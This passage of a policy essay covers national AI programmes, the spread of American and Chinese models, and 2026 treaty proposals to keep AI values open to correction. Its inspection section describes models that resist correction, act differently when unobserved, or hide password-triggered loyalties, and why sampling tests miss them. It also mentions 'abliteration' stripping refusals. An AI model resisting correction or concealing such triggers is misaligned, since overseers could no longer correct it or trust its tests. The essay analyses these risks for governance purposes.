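European programmes emphasise languages more than doctrine. In OpenEuroLLM, which began in 2025, about 20 organisations are building open models for all the EU's official languages. The project's budget of €37.4 million would buy about 1,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each. That is less than 2 percent of the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, although the project can also use public supercomputers. India approved about $1.25 billion for its national AI mission in 2024 and chose the company Sarvam to build a model for Indian languages. In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates has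 trained its Falcon models, and the Saudi company Humain promotes its Arabic model, ALLaM, as fluent in Islamic culture and values.

Developers in several of these countries have also built on foreign models. Russia's T-Bank used Alibaba's Qwen to make its T-pro models, and a university in Abu Dhabi used Qwen to make the reasoning model K2 Think. Sarvam based a 2025 model on one from France's Mistral.

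A country that does this gains some independence, because the maker can't switch the model off and local developers can retrain it. But they will probably correct only the faults they look for. An Indian ministry that adapted Qwen would surely check what it says about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims, and might never ask it about Xinjiang. Any Chinese restrictions on what the model says about Xinjiang would then remain in an Indian product, even though no one in India chose them.

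A country that adapts another country's model also depends on the maker for the next one. If Alibaba stopped publishing its best work, India could keep using the old version indefinitely, but it would fall further behind each year. Adapting a model is a good way to get a chatbot that speaks Tamil and follows Indian law, but it does not make India a third power that could resist the other two.

### How far American and Chinese systems have spread

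Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers' models made up about 17 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in the year to August 2025, compared with about 16 percent for American developers' models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of the text in an average week over roughly the same year, up from about 1 percent in late 2024. These figures are more than a year old and mainly measure what programmers use. They leave out copies that companies run privately, and download counts don't show how many people use a model.

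Drexel adds that Chinese "smart city" systems, which come with surveillance equipment, are already spreading across developing countries. He thinks India is better placed to compete with China on price, which makes it a useful partner for the United States.

The United States mostly exports chips and access to closed models. On the day he signed the rule against "woke" AI, President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. It has since approved much larger sales of an older chip, the H200, to China. According to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University, about ten Chinese companies may buy up to 75,000 each, or about 750,000 in total. Beijing has resisted the purchases.

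Of these exports, chips probably help pluralism most, because a country that buys them can train a model with any values it likes.

### How many rivals would be enough?

A balance of power needs at least two rival blocs, but with only two, if one collapses or falls too far behind, the other has no equal. Each additional bloc makes the balance more robust but adds another government that could lose control of its AI. Suppose each bloc has a 20 percent chance of dropping out of the competition and a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that all these events are independent.

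| Number of blocs | Chance that at least two stay in the competition | Chance that at least one loses control |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 19% |
| 3 | 90% | 27% |
| 4 | 97% | 34% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% |

On these invented numbers, a third bloc adds 26 points of security and 8 points of risk, while a fourth adds about as much risk as security. Three blocs, or perhaps four, would therefore be best. If losing control of a superintelligence would be fatal for everyone, even the third bloc might not be worth the risk, because a rogue superintelligence, unlike some political mistakes, probably would not stay inside one country.

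The blocs would also have to differ from one another. Four countries that ran adapted copies of Qwen would share many of its faults, so comparing them would reveal little. At least one bloc, and preferably most, would have to let its people change course. Each would also have to be able to resist the leader, through comparable AI, the ability to disrupt the leader's project, or nuclear weapons that still worked.

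Present trends provide only part of this. No third country is close to the United States or China in AI, and if AI speeds up its own development, the American advantage in computing power could quickly end the near balance between those two. For now, China and Russia probably owe their political independence more to their nuclear weapons than to their AI. Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor leading AI. Brazil or Indonesia can still use the competition between American and Chinese suppliers to bargain, and switch if one asks too much, but only while there are two suppliers.

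## Could governments agree to keep AI values open to change?

A balance of power between national AI systems may not last, and while it lasts it protects oppressive governments as well as free ones. Governments could instead try to keep political change possible by treaty. They would not have to agree on which values are right, but they would need at least these commitments:

- No state uses AI to impose its political order on other countries.
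- No state builds an AI system that resists later correction.
- Every state discloses the changes that developers make to models for political reasons.

The declarations and talks of 2026 deal almost entirely with safety and human control. Some of the testing they propose would help with a treaty to keep AI values open to change, but governments would have to negotiate the political terms almost from scratch.

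### What could inspectors see?

Nuclear inspectors can weigh a country's uranium and compare the total with its records. Inspectors of AI values would have to rely on a model's behavior, its developer's documents and information about who can change the model.

Inspectors could check whether a state was imposing its political order abroad by testing the models it exports and reading the contracts. A contract shows whether the supplier can rewrite the model or switch it off remotely, and whether the buyer can stop using it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a buyer's right to cut off a model in an emergency to be a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Inspectors could run a drill to confirm that the buyer can do this. Satellite images would reveal most very large data centres, but not what a government planned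 to do with them, because a data centre used to design medicines could also be used to run a propaganda campaign.

The word "impose" would cause disputes too. If a president buys Chinese surveillance systems to watch the opposition, China has imposed nothing on the president, but the opposition might say that China has imposed the systems on them. An American chatbot could also change the political views of millions of foreigners who freely chose to use it.

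Resistance to correction is easier to test. Inspectors could have the developer train a copy of the model to reverse one of its behaviours, such as refusing to help organise a petition, and then check whether the change held when the model had no sign that anyone was testing it. But rare faults would be hard to find. If a model resisted correction in one situation out of 10,000, then 1,000 random tests would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding the fault, and a 95 percent chance would take about 30,000 tests. Random tests would almost certainly miss a secret loyalty that appeared only after a password, and inspectors could not discover undeclared models by testing the declared ones.

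A model could also pass every test while obeying a dictator. The treaty would therefore have to specify who must be able to correct a system. If it names only the government in office, policy can still change, but it might become impossible to replace that government.

Disclosure would be the easiest of these commitments, because companies already prepare much of the information for their own governments. Chinese companies compile keyword libraries and question banks, and American vendors make disclosures to federal agencies. Inspectors could read these documents and then test the model with paired requests. To check whether a data centre was running the model they had examined, they could compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Changing even one of the model's parameters changes the hash.

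Inspectors could not see a company's motives. A company may avoid a subject because it fears an official, without any written order for inspectors to find. A newspaper that a developer left out of the training data may leave no obvious trace in the model. Beijing might also refuse to let foreigners read the keyword libraries, which amount to a list of what the censors fear.

The most important systems would be the hardest to inspect. No government is likely to let a rival's inspectors retrain a copy of its best military AI, because the inspectors might steal the model or learn its weaknesses. They could work inside the developer's data centre and take away only the test results, but they would have to trust equipment that the other side controlled.

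### What governments said in 2026

| Agreement or proposal | Main subjects | Political values |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Testing, accountability, incident reports | Not mentioned |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Common testing, independent oversight | Not among the listed elements |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Human control, openness, outside checks, public benefit | Not in the four guardrails |
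| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI, safety | Mentioned directly |
| Trump–Xi meeting, September | Dialogue on risks and benefits, incident channel | Not mentioned in the AI terms |

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. Nine countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan, signed it that day, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories.

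The Call commits developers to building ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. That would help with correction, but a government may be able to switch off a model without being able to change its values. The Call requires developers to support independent testing only "where appropriate", and it sets no common risk limits.

One clause could make a model's values harder to correct. Developers acknowledge the danger of removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that removes its tendency to refuse requests. The same technique can remove a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square. If governments made every refusal hard to remove, political restrictions in open-weight models would last longer too. A safety rule could avoid this by protecting only refusals related to named dangers, such as biological weapons.

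At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press for it. The framework he described contains nothing on political values. In July, however, he had named human rights as one of four priorities for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). If the framework included rights to speak, organise and vote, those rights would protect people's ability to change their government.

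Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, to agree a Manchester Compact on AI during the British presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the first proposed guardrail is that "AI does what we want" and that people can step in when it goes wrong. The Compact would have to define "we", since an AI that does what a ruling party wants is also under human control. Prime Minister Andy Burnham added that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". That is a political value, and Saudi Arabia, a G20 member, could hardly sign up to it because it is an absolute monarchy.

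China's 2023 initiative comes closest to the ban on imposing a political order. In it, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. China also asks developers to align AI with "humanity's common values", which include democracy and freedom. Both words are on its list of core socialist values, so it can accept them without changing what its chatbots say. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It could give poorer countries more say, but it would not by itself settle which values an AI should hold.

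Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. Their most concrete result on AI came during Xi's September visit to Washington, when they agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Berkowitz also wrote that, according to the White House, both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still called it AI.

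Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he hoped to exchange model-testing standards with China, according to Ifeng's *Bessent: US to Focus on "Super Intelligence" in Talks With China at APEC in Shenzhen* (2026). At the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule could make an accidental war less likely, but it would not protect citizens from their own army if its human commanders were loyal to one ruler.

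### Why values are harder than safety

An engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes control would harm both the United States and China, so each gains if the other is careful. The political values of AI pose no such shared threat. American officials see their purchasing rule as a way to remove ideology, and would probably describe a change they demanded under it as a correction for accuracy. Chinese officials see their rule as a matter of sovereignty, and would describe a change as compliance with the law. If a treaty required governments to disclose only changes made "for political reasons", both could honestly report that they had made none.

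A better test would require developers to disclose every change they made because a government asked for it or its law required it, whether the government called the aim neutrality, stability or safety. Vought's guidance for American agencies already uses a similar test for changes that other governments require, and a treaty would extend it to a country's own rules. The test would still miss changes that companies make under informal pressure or out of caution, by guessing what officials want.

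The two governments differ on more than definitions. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that during the September visit Xi described the two countries as having different "social systems and development paths". The Party could see a promise to let citizens replace the values in the country's AI as a promise to let them replace the Party. An American president might refuse to let Chinese inspectors judge whether a federal chatbot was neutral.

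Still, each government has a strong interest in not living under the other's system. Suppose each values its own dominance at 1, continued independence for both at 0.8, and domination by its rival at 0. If a government thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning a race, racing is worth 0.6, less than the 0.8 it would get from a treaty that reliably protects independence. The treaty remains better as long as the chance that the rival cheats and wins is below 25 percent, since at 25 percent the treaty is worth 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Two governments can therefore want the same treaty even if they despise each other's values.

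The bargain fails if one side is confident enough of winning. A government that gave itself a 90 percent chance would refuse the treaty on these numbers, and America's large advantage in computing power could make its government that confident. An agreement is probably easiest to reach while both sides are unsure who will win, even though inspection methods will be less developed then. Rivals would also compete over the treaty's wording, as Drexel's model of joint controls implies.

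### How a treaty could protect the rulers who sign it

Governments negotiating a treaty have an obvious reason to protect themselves. A ban on imposing a political order could easily become a ban on helping another country's dissidents. A rule that only "competent authorities" may correct an AI could protect those already in power from everyone else. If the governments then let AI systems enforce the treaty, as in AI 2027, later governments might be unable to escape it.

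Narrower wording would reduce the danger. The treaty could forbid AI-run coups, cyberattacks and covert propaganda abroad while expressly allowing open criticism, broadcasting and asylum. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is an encouraging case, in which the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs but also to respect human rights. Soviet dissidents formed a group the next year to report violations. The government jailed many of them, but it could not deny having signed the promise they cited.

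In an AI treaty, a commitment to non-interference carries the most risk of lock-in and a commitment to disclosure carries the least, because knowing what a government has changed does not oblige anyone to keep the change.

### Exit, review and amendment

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, includes all the usual provisions for keeping an agreement open to change, but each has worked less well than the text suggests.

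A party may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice, and it tested a bomb in 2006. An exit clause lets a new government leave a bad agreement, but it also lets a government leave when it thinks it can win an arms race. The notice period matters more for AI because capability could grow quickly. If it doubled every month, a system could become eight times as capable in three months. Inspections would therefore have to continue throughout the notice period. A longer period would be safer, though it would also bind a reforming government for longer.

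The treaty's parties hold a review conference every five years. The treaty also required them to decide after 25 years whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, which removed the only date when it could have lapsed. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Governments have to talk at a review date, but they don't have to renew the agreement to keep it, as they would with an expiry date like the one on the American purchasing memo, unless they voted to remove that date.

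Amending the treaty is harder still. A majority of the parties must approve any change, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and no amendment has ever passed. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only countries that exploded a device before 1967, so India, which first tested one in 1974, cannot join as a nuclear power. If an AI treaty gave vetoes to the United States and China because they lead in 2026, it could preserve their rank long after other countries had caught up.

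An expiry date is the most useful of these devices for values, because it takes effect even when a veto blocks every amendment. The parties could let the limits on dangerous AI continue indefinitely but make the promises of non-interference lapse every four or five years unless each country renewed them. In countries with elected legislatures, the legislature could vote on renewal. In a one-party state, the same rulers would probably renew the promises each time, so the expiry date would do little for citizens. A government that expected the promises to lapse might also prepare by secretly building the system they forbade.
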